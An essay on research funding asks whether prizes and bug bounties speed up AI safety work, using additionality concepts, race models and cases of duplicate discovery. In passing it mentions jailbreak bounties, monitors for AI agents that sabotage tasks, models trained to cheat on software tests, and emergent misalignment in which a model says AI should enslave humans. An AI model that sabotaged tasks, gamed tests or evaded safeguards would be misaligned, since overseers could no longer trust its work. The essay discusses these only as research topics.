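# Do prizes and bug bounties speed up AI safety research?

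## What does it mean for a prize to speed up research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their developers never intended. Most researchers in the field are paid through grants or salaries from companies, universities or charities. A smaller amount of money comes from prizes and bug bounties, which pay outsiders after they produce a result. Funders usually hope these payments will lead to useful safety techniques sooner. Whether they do depends on what people would have done without the money, which nobody can observe.

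Two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds from late 2017 to the end of 2018, illustrate the problem. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.) After *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) named the first six winners, a reader of the online forum LessWrong replied that the prize had spurred them to put some actual effort into alignment. The reader, a self-described amateur, was confident that the money was not the reason and guessed that it was the signal that serious researchers wanted to hear from people like them. In the next round, the first prize of $5,000 went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on the ways a learning agent can end up misaligned. A commenter on that round's *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) did not see the point of this award, because the paper was already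 in progress and the commenter took the prize to be for work that would not otherwise have happened.

The amateur was a new person working on the problem, while Everitt and Hutter, if the commenter was right, would have finished their paper anyway. Many cases fall between these two. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round with a post on how optimising for a proxy goes wrong, reported that about a fifth of the post had sat in a drafts folder for months and that he would probably never have finished it without the prize. His account is useful evidence, but he had just won $5,000 and said only "probably".

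### Ways of paying for research

An *inducement prize* is a reward announced in advance for reaching a stated goal. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School traced the current interest in them to 1996, when the XPRIZE Foundation offered $10 million for a privately launched, reusable craft that could carry people into suborbital space. A small example from AI is the contest that the trading firm Jane Street opened in February 2026. Entrants had to find the inputs that set off hidden behaviour in three language models, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* by the contestant tushard.

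A *recognition prize* rewards work already done, with no goal set in advance. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) awarded $48,000 this way in September 2026, after $27,000 in July, for research on AI systems that accept correction. A recognition prize can't speed up the work it rewards, but Harms hopes that regular, predictable and large awards will lead researchers to aim for later ones. Any speedup would therefore have to come in future work.

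The AI Alignment Prize falls somewhere between the two. Its organisers announced each round, but the only goal they set was good ideas about alignment. The third round opened in the spring of 2018 and accepted anything posted since 1 January of that year, so an entrant could win with something written before the round began.

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in a product. Software companies have long used them to find security holes. In March 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to ways of abusing its AI products that pose a real risk but don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*).

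A *grant* pays in advance for a proposed piece of work. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists 11 groups that together received more than $5 million. *Patronage*, which overlaps with grants, is a private funder's support for chosen people or groups, usually before the results exist. The funder bets on the people more than on the proposal. The largest case in AI safety is the $160 million that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a policy of funding teams generously when the funder believes in them.

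Economists call grants and patronage *push funding*, because they pay for effort in advance, and prizes and bounties *pull funding*, because they pay for results afterwards. Attaching conditions to a grant doesn't by itself make it pull funding. For example, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring success and computing needs. Both are inputs, so the whole grant is still push funding.

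OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that pull funding lets a funder pay only for work that turned out to be valuable, without guessing beforehand who will produce it, but concedes in a footnote that the prize need not have caused the winning work. Every result a funder pays for could therefore be valuable and still have happened without the prize.

### Four meanings of additionality

In evaluations of public spending, *additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred, or not as soon, without the funding. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without it. The *Additionality Guide* (English Partnerships, 2008), written for British regeneration projects, gives a simple example. Jobs in an area are expected to rise from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years with a programme, and to 15,000 without it. Only 5,000 of the 12,000 new jobs are therefore due to the programme.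 Evaluators call the other 7,000, which would have come anyway, *deadweight*.

Deadweight, the share of a scheme's results that would have happened without it, is often large. *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, 2009) pooled more than 280 evaluations of UK economic development schemes and put average deadweight at about 40 percent, with individual estimates ranging from zero to 98 percent. These schemes are a poor guide to deadweight in research prizes, but the wide range is a good reason not to assume a figure for prizes.

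People who call a prize "additional" may mean any of four things. Suppose a funder offers a prize for a monitor that reliably catches an AI agent sabotaging its task.

- More effort: a team that would have spent two months on monitors spends four.
- Different effort: a team drops its work on something else and builds monitors, or tries a riskier design than it otherwise would have.
- A result that would never have come: without the prize, nobody ever builds this monitor.
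- A result that comes sooner: the monitor exists in March, and without the prize it would have existed in September.

Research on innovation policy has names for most of these. In *Measuring the Effects of Public Support Schemes on Firms' Innovation Activities*, Falk (2006) uses "input additionality" for a firm raising its own spending and "scope additionality" for its moving into new areas or finding new partners. "Output additionality" refers to results the firm would not have achieved alone, and "acceleration additionality" to a faster project. The signs of acceleration are an earlier start, a shorter project or earlier access to the results. Changes in how a firm works are called "behavioural additionality". Gök's *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* dates that term to 1995, when those who coined it objected that figures for spending and output did not show what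 happened inside the firm.

Support can change what firms spend or how they behave without producing more results. In Falk's survey of about 1,200 Austrian firms, supported firms tended to raise their spending on innovation immediately, but added results appeared only above a threshold of support. *R&D and innovation policy in the Western Balkans* compares supported small and medium-sized firms in six countries with similar unsupported ones, and reports changed behaviour but no added spending or output. So evidence that a prize made people work harder, or work on something new, does not show that it produced results.

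For AI safety, the meaning to test is the last on the list, a result that comes sooner. Effort matters here only through what it produces and when. Results that would never have come otherwise are probably rare, at least for problems that several teams already care about, because if one team doesn't build the monitor, another likely will a bit later. Such a result can still be counted as a very long delay avoided. The quantity to measure is the *speed-up*, the time between when a result arrived and when it would have arrived without the funding. It depends heavily on how many others are working on the problem and how fast they are going.

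A funder can also claim less credit for speeding up research than for causing research that would not otherwise have happened. According to a provisional draft of a government *Policy Evaluation Glossary*, when public action brings forward a project that was likely to happen eventually, the benefit is the value of the change in timing, not the total benefit of the project. If a prize means the monitor is ready in March instead of September, the funder can claim credit for the six extra months of having it.

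Even the people involved can find it hard to tell whether work would never have been done without a prize or would only have been done later. In the comments under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last *Announcement*, on the fourth and final round of the AI Alignment Prize, one researcher thought that an essay setting out a research agenda would probably not exist without the prize, "or at least, it would be significantly delayed". Those are quite different answers for a funder trying to work out what the prize achieved. Neither shows how much time the field gained, because someone else might have published the same ideas. If that would have happened a month later, the field gained a month, however long the essay would otherwise have waited.

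When a prize leads people to do different work, it can speed up one result by delaying another. OscarD warns that a prize may draw people away from more important work. If the team in the example set aside a better project to build its monitor, an estimate of the prize's effect should also count the delay to that project.

Organisers mostly have counts of entries and payments, which can't show whether a prize sped up research. Mowshowitz and colleagues declared the first round a success after receiving over 40 entries, more than they had hoped for. LessWrong's page on the prize gives 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds. It also gives 197 entries, 32 winners and $274,000 for a later contest, the ELK prize, on getting AI systems to report what they know. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026.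 All of these are gross figures, like the 12,000 jobs. A newcomer's first attempt and a paper that was nearly done each count as one entry. Payments are no better as a measure, since they show what the funder spent.

Judges may still have good reason to reward work that would have happened anyway. Paul Christiano, who funded the prize, was evidently the person who replied to the commenter who objected to the Everitt and Hutter award. He argued that if winning work had to depend on the prize, every winner would have an incentive to make their work look as if it did, and nobody could assess the claim any more. His longer-term aim was a world in which good alignment work reliably gets paid. That seems a sensible way to judge entries, but it means the case for speed-up rests on what researchers come to expect from future prizes, which is harder to check than whether one paper was already written.

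### Flaws and fixes

The AI safety research that a prize might speed up includes training methods that make a model behave as intended, tests that measure dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, tools for inspecting what goes on inside a model, and safeguards against misuse. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's grantees include one group building monitors for scheming by AI agents and another working on detecting engineered biological threats. The research also includes finding flaws, which means showing that a particular model or safeguard fails in a particular way.

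Bounties mostly pay people to find flaws, not to develop techniques that fix them. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its top reward for a *universal jailbreak*, one reusable input that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) now offers $50,000 for one that gets past the company's biological safeguards. Someone who wins the reward has shown that the safeguard fails. The company's engineers then have to work out why, change the model or the filters around it, and check that a slightly different input doesn't also work. They may block that one input without learning anything that helps them block the next.

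This gives two dates to track, when someone finds the flaw and when a fix is in place. A bounty can lead to earlier discovery without an earlier fix, for instance when engineers already have a long queue of known problems. It can also speed up both, since nobody repairs a flaw they don't know about. A bounty's terms can favour flaws that have a clear fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as willing to consider flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

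Some contests pay entrants to fix flaws. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for autonomous systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in source code (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The security firm Trail of Bits (2025), which took second place, reports that teams lost points for incorrect patches and believes this decided its own ranking. The entrants built tools that anyone could run on other code, and such a tool is much closer to a technique than a list of bugs is.

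### Why the date matters

Timing matters little in most public spending. Houses built a year late, for example, still provide most of their benefit. English Partnerships says evaluators might discount benefits when timing differs very widely, but expects this to matter for only a few projects.

A safety technique is most useful if it exists before the systems that need it. In the monitor example, suppose that a company plans a June release for an agent capable of serious sabotage. Finishing the monitor in March instead of September puts it in place three months before the release. Finishing it in September instead of the following March also saves six months, but the agent will have run unmonitored all summer, and the monitor can't undo any damage done in that time. It would still be useful for later agents.

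Funders in the field use much the same terms. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for independent researchers and says that alignment research has to keep pace as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. Resolution plans to use its grant to accelerate progress, or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard. That evidence is also more useful before a system is released than after. Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations to give out money faster.

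## How much time can a prize save when others are already working on the problem?

Suppose several teams are independently trying to build the sabotage monitor. The *hazard rate*, h, is a team's chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not yet succeeded. If h is 0.1 a year, a team working alone would take ten years on average, though it might succeed in the first month or still have nothing after thirty years.

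The chance that one team has still not succeeded after t years is exp(−ht). If N teams work independently, the chance that none has succeeded is the product of their N individual chances, or exp(−Nht). This is the same as the chance for a single team with a hazard rate of Nh, so the hazard rates add, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(Nh).

Suppose a prize brings in m more teams, as good as the others. The expected wait falls from 1/(Nh) to 1/((N+m)h), which saves m/(N(N+m)h). When N is much larger than m, doubling the number of teams already at work cuts the saving to about a quarter. The table shows the effect of two extra teams when h is 0.1 a year. Its last column gives the chance that somebody succeeds within two years.

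| Teams already working | Expected wait, without and with two more | Time saved | Chance of success within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years, 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 33.0%, 55.1% |
| 5 | 2 years, 1.4 years | 7 months | 63.2%, 75.3% |
| 10 | 12 months, 10 months | 2 months | 86.5%, 90.9% |
| 20 | 6 months, 5.5 months | 17 days | 98.2%, 98.8% |

A prize that attracts two more teams saves 2.5 years if two teams are already working on the problem, but only 17 days if twenty are. These figures assume a hazard rate (h) of 0.1, which is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure for any safety problem. All the waits are proportional to 1/h, so if better tools made every team ten times as fast, the 2.5 years would shrink to three months and the 17 days to less than two.

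A prize may also make existing teams work faster. Gallini and Scotchmer note in *Intellectual Property* (2002) that the size of a prize determines how quickly a firm invests in winning it. If twenty teams each become 10 percent faster, the effect is the same as adding two teams.

New rivals can have the opposite effect, leading existing teams to do less. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models a patent race with the same mathematical structure, in which identical firms each decide how much to invest and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Each firm invests less as the number of firms rises. If the arrival of two new teams led all 22 to cut their effort by 5 percent, the saving would be 8 days instead of 17. In Loury's model, the first success still comes earlier on average with more firms, provided that firms cut back only a little when a rival spends more.

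### Working to a deadline

If a result is only useful before some date, the chance of getting it by then matters more than the average wait. With D years to go, the chance that at least one team succeeds in time is 1 − exp(−NhD). The last column of the table sets D to two years. Adding two teams raises the chance by 22 percentage points when two are already working, but by only 0.6 points when twenty are, because at least one of the twenty would almost certainly succeed in time anyway.

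A closer deadline reduces the disadvantage of adding teams to a crowded field. If the agent that needs the monitor is due for release in three months, two extra teams raise the chance of having it in time from 4.9 to 9.5 percent when two teams are already working, and from 39.3 to 42.3 percent when twenty are. The gains are 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points. When all the teams together will probably still miss the deadline, each extra team adds about hD to the chance of success, however many others there are. A funder should therefore consider how soon the result is needed before deciding that a problem is too crowded for a prize.

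### Where the extra teams come from

The formula counts only teams that would not have worked on the problem without the prize. If both entrants were already building monitors and would have continued at the same pace, m is zero and the prize saves no time.

Entrants who come from another problem speed up the monitor but delay work on the problem they leave. If two of the four teams on another problem join the twenty already working on the monitor, the monitor arrives on average 17 days sooner and the other result 2.5 years later. The move is worthwhile only if having the monitor a day earlier is worth at least about 55 times as much as having the other result a day earlier.

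Moving teams from a crowded problem to a neglected one looks much better. If two of the twenty teams working on the monitor join a problem that has only two, the monitor arrives about 20 days later and the other result arrives 2.5 years sooner. So a prize can help by diverting researchers, and this might be most of the good that a prize for a neglected problem does.

### Dead ends and new approaches

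Treating the teams as independent is probably the least realistic assumption so far. Teams in one field read the same papers and often try the same approach. Suppose all twenty use one approach, and there is a 60 percent chance that it can work at all. If it can't, every team using it will fail. The chance of a monitor within two years is then 58.9 percent, and two more teams on the same approach raise it to only 59.3 percent.

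If the two new teams instead try a second approach, independent of the first and also 60 percent likely to be workable, the chance rises to 67.0 percent, a gain more than twenty times as large as when they join the first approach. Even if the second approach is only 20 percent likely to be workable, the gain is seven times as large. The newcomers' choice matters much less in a field with only two teams, where adding two more gives a 33.0 percent chance if they join the old approach and 35.6 percent if they try a new one.

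If an approach may be a dead end, a lack of progress is also evidence that it can't work. The simplest model leaves this out, so a team that has tried for five years is no closer to success than one that started today. But if twenty teams have spent a year on an approach without success, the chance that it can work falls from 60 percent to about 17 percent. A prize announced then will do much more if it attracts people with other ideas.

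The atomic bomb project is a well-known example of backing several approaches at once. According to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), US authorities initially supported five ways of producing fissionable material, and their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two leading methods were gaseous diffusion and centrifugal separation. The centrifuges proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of low-income countries, so the approach could work, but not soon enough for the wartime project.

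Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* makes the usual argument that prizes attract new approaches, because a prize sets the goal but leaves the method open and so draws in unusual entrants. Challenge Works runs prizes itself, but the race model gives this claim some support. In the model, an entrant who joins twenty teams on the shared approach has about a 3 percent chance of ever winning, compared with about 26 percent for an entrant who alone tries the equally promising second approach, because the twenty may all fail together. This assumes that the prize stays open until somebody wins and that the entrant has a second approach to try.

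### Delays that money can't shorten

Some steps have to happen one after another. Scherer works through an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft and can build one or more prototypes, each of which takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which takes another 20 months to finish, and a 60 percent chance of being a poor one, which takes another 50. An air force that builds several at once continues with a good one if there is one.

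With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months. With two, it falls to 50.8 months, because the chance that both are poor is only 36 percent. A third prototype saves another 4.3 months, a fourth 2.6 and a fifth 1.6. The total can't fall below 40 months however many prototypes are built, because even a good design needs 20 months of prototyping and 20 of development.

In the race model, a fixed delay that every team faces doesn't change the average time saved, but it leaves less time to work before a deadline. Suppose the monitor teams all have to spend the first of their two years waiting for a model capable enough to test on. Adding two teams to the two already working then raises the chance of meeting the deadline from 18 to 33 percent, a gain of 15 points, compared with 22 without the delay. If the delay is longer than the time remaining, extra teams can't raise that chance.

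Newcomers often have to hire people, learn the field and build their tools, which the existing teams have already done. If that takes six months, the time saved with two existing teams falls from 2.5 years to about 2.3. With twenty existing teams it falls from 17 days to 6, because there is a good chance that one of them will finish before the newcomers get started. Newcomers who need six months to start don't improve the chance of meeting a deadline three months away.

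### Secrecy between rivals

Teams competing for money have a reason to keep partial results to themselves. If they previously shared them, a prize can lower every team's hazard rate while it adds teams. The result arrives later than it would have without the prize if h falls by a fraction greater than m/(N+m). With two existing teams and two new ones, secrecy would have to halve each team's speed to cancel the benefit. With twenty existing teams and two new ones, a 9 percent slowdown is enough to cancel it, and a 15 percent slowdown makes the monitor arrive about 13 days later than with no prize.

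A prize could slow AI safety research if it leads entrants to withhold their results, because many researchers in the field post early results and build on each other's work. Contest rules can reduce this risk, for example by requiring entrants to publish as they go. The risk is greatest in crowded fields, where a prize also saves the least time.

### What the runner-up's date reveals

Williams writes in *Innovation inducement prizes* that the fundamental problem in evaluating a prize is that we can't observe what would have happened without it. A second team sometimes gives us a clue by reaching the same result soon after the winner. Without the winner, the runner-up would have been first, so the gap between them estimates how much time the winner saved, as long as the runner-up finished when it would have finished anyway.

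The time a prize saves can be very different from the gap between the winner and the runner-up. In the race where a prize adds two teams to twenty, one of the original twenty wins ten times out of eleven, and the prize then saves no time, however far behind the runner-up is. One time in eleven a newcomer wins, and without the prize it would have taken another six months, on average, for one of the original twenty to succeed. The average saving is therefore one eleventh of six months, or about 17 days, the same as the formula gives. The average gap between winner and runner-up is about 174 days, so a funder who credited the whole gap to the prize would overstate its effect about tenfold.

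The gap between the winner's and runner-up's finishing dates equals the time the prize saved only if, without the prize, the runner-up would still have finished on the same date and nobody, including the winner, would have finished sooner. If the prize brought in both teams, the gap understates the time saved, and the right comparison is with the first team to finish among those that would have worked on the problem anyway.

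The gap also doesn't measure how much a prize speeds up the teams, and it can be misleading. Suppose a prize attracts no new teams but makes the four existing ones twice as fast. The expected wait falls from 30 months to 15, and the average gap between the first two finishers falls from 40 months to 20. An observer might take the closer finish as a sign that the prize made no difference, even though a more effective prize would make the finish closer. Gallini and Scotchmer mention the human genome project, which a private firm accelerated in the hope of winning rights over gene sequences. In that kind of race, a small gap could be a sign that rivalry sped up the work.

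The runner-up test, which compares when the first and second teams finished, also has practical problems. Many teams stop when someone else wins, so there is no second date. Others finish early because they have read the winner's paper. A contest deadline also bunches entries together just before it. The test is most useful when the second team didn't know about the winner or the prize, which is probably rare in a field where people follow each other's work.

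### Do races bring too much research or too little?

Nelson, Loury and the economist Brian Wright all studied several teams pursuing one goal, but they disagreed about the value of the extra teams. In Nelson's fighter example, a second prototype saves time and also lowers the expected cost from $90 million to $88 million, because a poor design costs much more to finish than a good one. A third prototype raises the expected cost by about $3 million, which is worth paying if each month saved is worth $1 million. Nelson concluded, in a line Scherer quotes, that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

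Scherer's main objection is that Nelson left out the option of testing designs one at a time. Building up to three prototypes in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, costs only $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work mainly saves time, so how much of it to fund depends on what the time is worth. In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson says the case for parallel work is strongest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

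Loury's model is less favourable to rivalry. Each firm spends more than would be best for society because it ignores that its own gain in the race is partly other firms' loss. Too many firms also enter. The simple race shows why. A team that joins N others has a 1/(N+1) chance of winning a prize worth V. The value it adds for everyone else is the time saved, 1/(N(N+1)h), multiplied by B, the value of having the result for one year. Its expected winnings exceed this value whenever V is more than B/(Nh).

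B/(Nh) is the value of having the result for six months if twenty teams are already at work, or for five years if two are. It is also the value of the winner's expected lead over the next finisher. A funder who could pay winners exactly what their lead is worth would give potential entrants roughly the right incentive to join.

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, treated the same problem as a reason to choose carefully between patents, prizes and contracts. As Challenge Works summarises the argument, rivals racing for a large prize may duplicate each other's work, hide their findings, and together spend more than the solution is worth, while too small a prize attracts too little effort. The summary also recommends a prize equal to the innovation's full social value when the funder is well informed about costs and benefits, which seems hard to reconcile with the risk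 of duplication. Gallini and Scotchmer endorse a prize of that size for cases where only one firm is qualified to do the research. If twenty teams were racing, a prize that large would pay the winner for decades of benefits even though the winner had brought the result forward by only a few months.

Much of the disagreement between Nelson and Loury comes from who pays and who decides. In Nelson's model, the air force pays for every prototype and benefits from whichever is best, so it has no reason to fund an approach that isn't worth its cost. In Loury's model, each firm decides for itself and is trying to take the reward from the others. Both can be right about the same problem, since three coordinated teams may be a good investment even if thirty uncoordinated ones would be a poor one.

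Loury's result about too much research also assumes that the winner captures the whole benefit. In AI safety, the winner probably captures only a small part. A prize of $50,000, the size of OpenAI's top reward for a universal jailbreak, equals six months' benefit from a result worth $100,000 a year, and a monitor that reliably caught sabotage would surely be worth far more. So a prize of this size is unlikely to draw too many teams into safety research as a whole, although teams also compete for salaries, reputation and sales. It could still draw teams to the wrong problem within safety.

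*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) makes a more basic criticism of both Wright's model and the race models. They all assume that everyone knows how to turn money into results, which ignores the possibility that ideas are scarce. If only one person has thought of a way to build the monitor, that person has no real rivals, even if twenty teams share the same goal. A prize that gets this person to act could save years, even in a field that looks crowded. To estimate the saving, a funder would need to know how soon someone else would have had the same idea, which can't be learned by counting teams.

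## How soon would someone else have made the same discovery?

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases and concluded that inventions become inevitable once the right conditions are in place, whoever makes them. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so the discoveries that need special explanation are those made only once. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until others rediscovered them.

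If Merton was right, a prize can at most make a discovery happen sooner. Lists of duplicate discoveries can't show how much sooner, or even how common duplicates are, because nobody compiles a matching list of discoveries that only one person was close to making. Merton himself points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders cut the number of grants on a problem to avoid duplication, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

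Historians also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. Elkana argued that the supposed co-discoverers of energy conservation gave different answers to different problems, and that their work looks identical only in hindsight (cited in Bikard, 2013, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*).

### How often two teams finish together

A better estimate starts from every project in a field, not just the famous ones. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before a journal will publish it. The archive keeps the structure secret until publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had each finished the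 same or a very similar protein before a rival's result became public. These races involved about 5 percent of 67,297 projects.

In one race to determine a structure, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited its version on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited an almost identical one a week later. Irvine's became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, so without Irvine the field would have waited nine more weeks for the structure.

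Researchers tend to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27 percent, but the rate in the archive's data was 3 percent. A prizewinner's claim that others were about to publish the same thing is therefore weak evidence that the prize saved little time.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gets a similar figure from a 1966 survey in which 1.2 percent of scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published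 it after twenty years.

This calculation may make rediscovery look too slow. Hill and Stein's 3 percent covers only the months between submission and publication. If that period averages four months, the same risk is about 9 percent a year, and the chance that nobody else publishes within twenty years falls to 16 percent. The 16 percent could be too low, though, because rival teams often start at about the same time, so the risk may be highest when they are all finishing. Either way, someone else is unlikely to make the same discovery as a random project within two years. The chance is about 5 percent at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, and about 17 percent at the higher rate.

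### How far apart duplicates are

Bikard found duplicate discoveries by looking for pairs of papers, with no authors in common, that later papers usually cite together, and always in the same bracket when they do. This suggests that scientists credit both papers with the same discovery. He identified 720 pairs from the references in about 42,000 articles in 15 leading journals. The two papers in a pair appeared 1.8 months apart on average.

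The 1.8-month gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much time a discoverer usually saves. Bikard counted only pairs whose publication years differed by at most one, and scientists are probably less willing to share credit with a team that publishes much later. Editors also affect the gap, since 267 of the pairs appeared in the same issue of the same journal. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* describes a later dataset of 10,927 pairs, but Bikard built it from the same citation patterns, so the same caution applies.

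Other duplicates never become visible, because teams abandon or change their projects when a rival publishes. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a protein structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams whose rivals published after they had deposited. In that time they tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, so their finishing dates are a poor guide to when they would have finished without the rival.

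Wars provide a rare test, because scientists on one side can't easily see what the other side has found. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, which delayed the delivery of enemy journals by more than a year. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of war, whereas both sides should have continued to make the same discoveries if they didn't need to see each other's work. Similarly, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years before learning around 1990 that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

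Important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, structures that teams raced to solve received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy suggests that if an important idea has a 10 percent chance each year of being published by a rival, the chance that no rival publishes it within twenty years is only 12 percent. Long delays are most likely for discoveries that turn out to matter but didn't look important beforehand.

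This weakens the case for inducement prizes, because a funder can only announce a prize for a goal it already recognises as important, and other people have usually recognised it too. Nobody would have thought to offer a prize for the discoveries that others were least likely to make soon, so only a recognition prize, given afterwards, can reward them.

### Close finishes in AI safety

Two groups introduced much the same tool for inspecting language models in the autumn of 2023. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. The tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, is a second network that learns to rewrite the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to one recognisable idea. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, a group that included researchers from the nonprofit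 EleutherAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the technique to a small language model, on 4 October.

Going by these dates, the discovery would have come only 19 days later without Cunningham's group. But the groups were not independent. Anthropic had discussed the general approach in a 2022 paper on how networks store more features than they have neurons, and Lee Sharkey, a member of Cunningham's group, had posted early results with sparse autoencoders that December. If one group had never worked on the problem, the other might have started later or tried something else.

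A similar pair of papers appeared in October 2025. *Inoculation prompting* is a way to stop a model from learning a bad habit from its training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* gives the example of training a model on demonstrations of cheating on software tests, with prompts that explicitly request the cheating. The model then doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks it to. Daniel Tan and colleagues posted a paper on the same idea within days. Both papers call the method inoculation prompting, so the teams had evidently been in contact, and the posting dates probably reflect coordination more than when each team finished. Still, the field seems unlikely to have waited long for the idea if either team had dropped it.

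No other team seems to have reported *emergent misalignment* around the time Jan Betley and colleagues did, in February 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. They found the effect by accident while studying something else, and it is hard to see how a funder could have set it as a goal. Someone else might still have found it soon, because many people were fine-tuning models by then, but once the paper was out, nobody else could discover it independently.

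These are a few cases that people in the field remember, so they have the same selection problem as Ogburn and Thomas's list. AI safety has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Its researchers also share drafts and early results much more than structural biologists do, so fewer teams probably finish duplicate work before finding out about a rival.

### The argument over human-feedback training

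The longest argument in AI safety about what would have happened without a particular discovery is about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which some people wish had arrived later. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF as a step towards alignment. Critics thought it had mainly made AI products more useful and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

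Christiano replied in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF made little difference to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but by then someone else would be more likely to have developed it.

One commenter found this very confusing so soon after the success of ChatGPT, because they thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They argued that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of research investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

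Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that someone else would probably have done the work. It credited ChatGPT to John Schulman's team. Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had moved to language models after the success of GPT-3, and the comment argued that he would have developed RLHF "or something else equally good". If people had not adopted RLHF, it added, the most likely reason would have been that cruder alternatives worked just as well.

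Even if the $10 billion estimate is right, it measures what RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, not how much later a similar product would have appeared without the early RLHF research. If Schulman's team would have had an equally good method six months later, the early work brought the race forward by six months. The strongest argument against a large speed-up is that nobody needed to rediscover RLHF itself, because a substitute would have done. But this relies on a judgement about what one team would have done without the early work, and most of the people best placed to make that judgement were involved.

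The same applies to prizes for safety techniques. If a prize produces a new monitor for catching sabotage, the relevant date is when someone would have built any monitor that worked about as well without the prize. That could be much sooner than when someone would have thought of the same design.

### What a six-week delay changes

Removing effort raises the same question in reverse. Suppose ten equally capable companies are racing to build a more powerful AI system, and one stops work for six weeks while the others carry on.

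In the simple race model, the first success then comes at most about four days later on average, because nine tenths of the work continues. Six extra weeks of work by one company would bring it forward by about the same amount.

The same figure doesn't apply to all safety research, because some safety problems have only one team working on them, or none. Counting rivals can also understate the effect of a delay when the rivals depend on the leader. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Safety researchers also rely on each other's published work, so a delay to a leading team could slow the others too.

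### Who would do the work without a prize?

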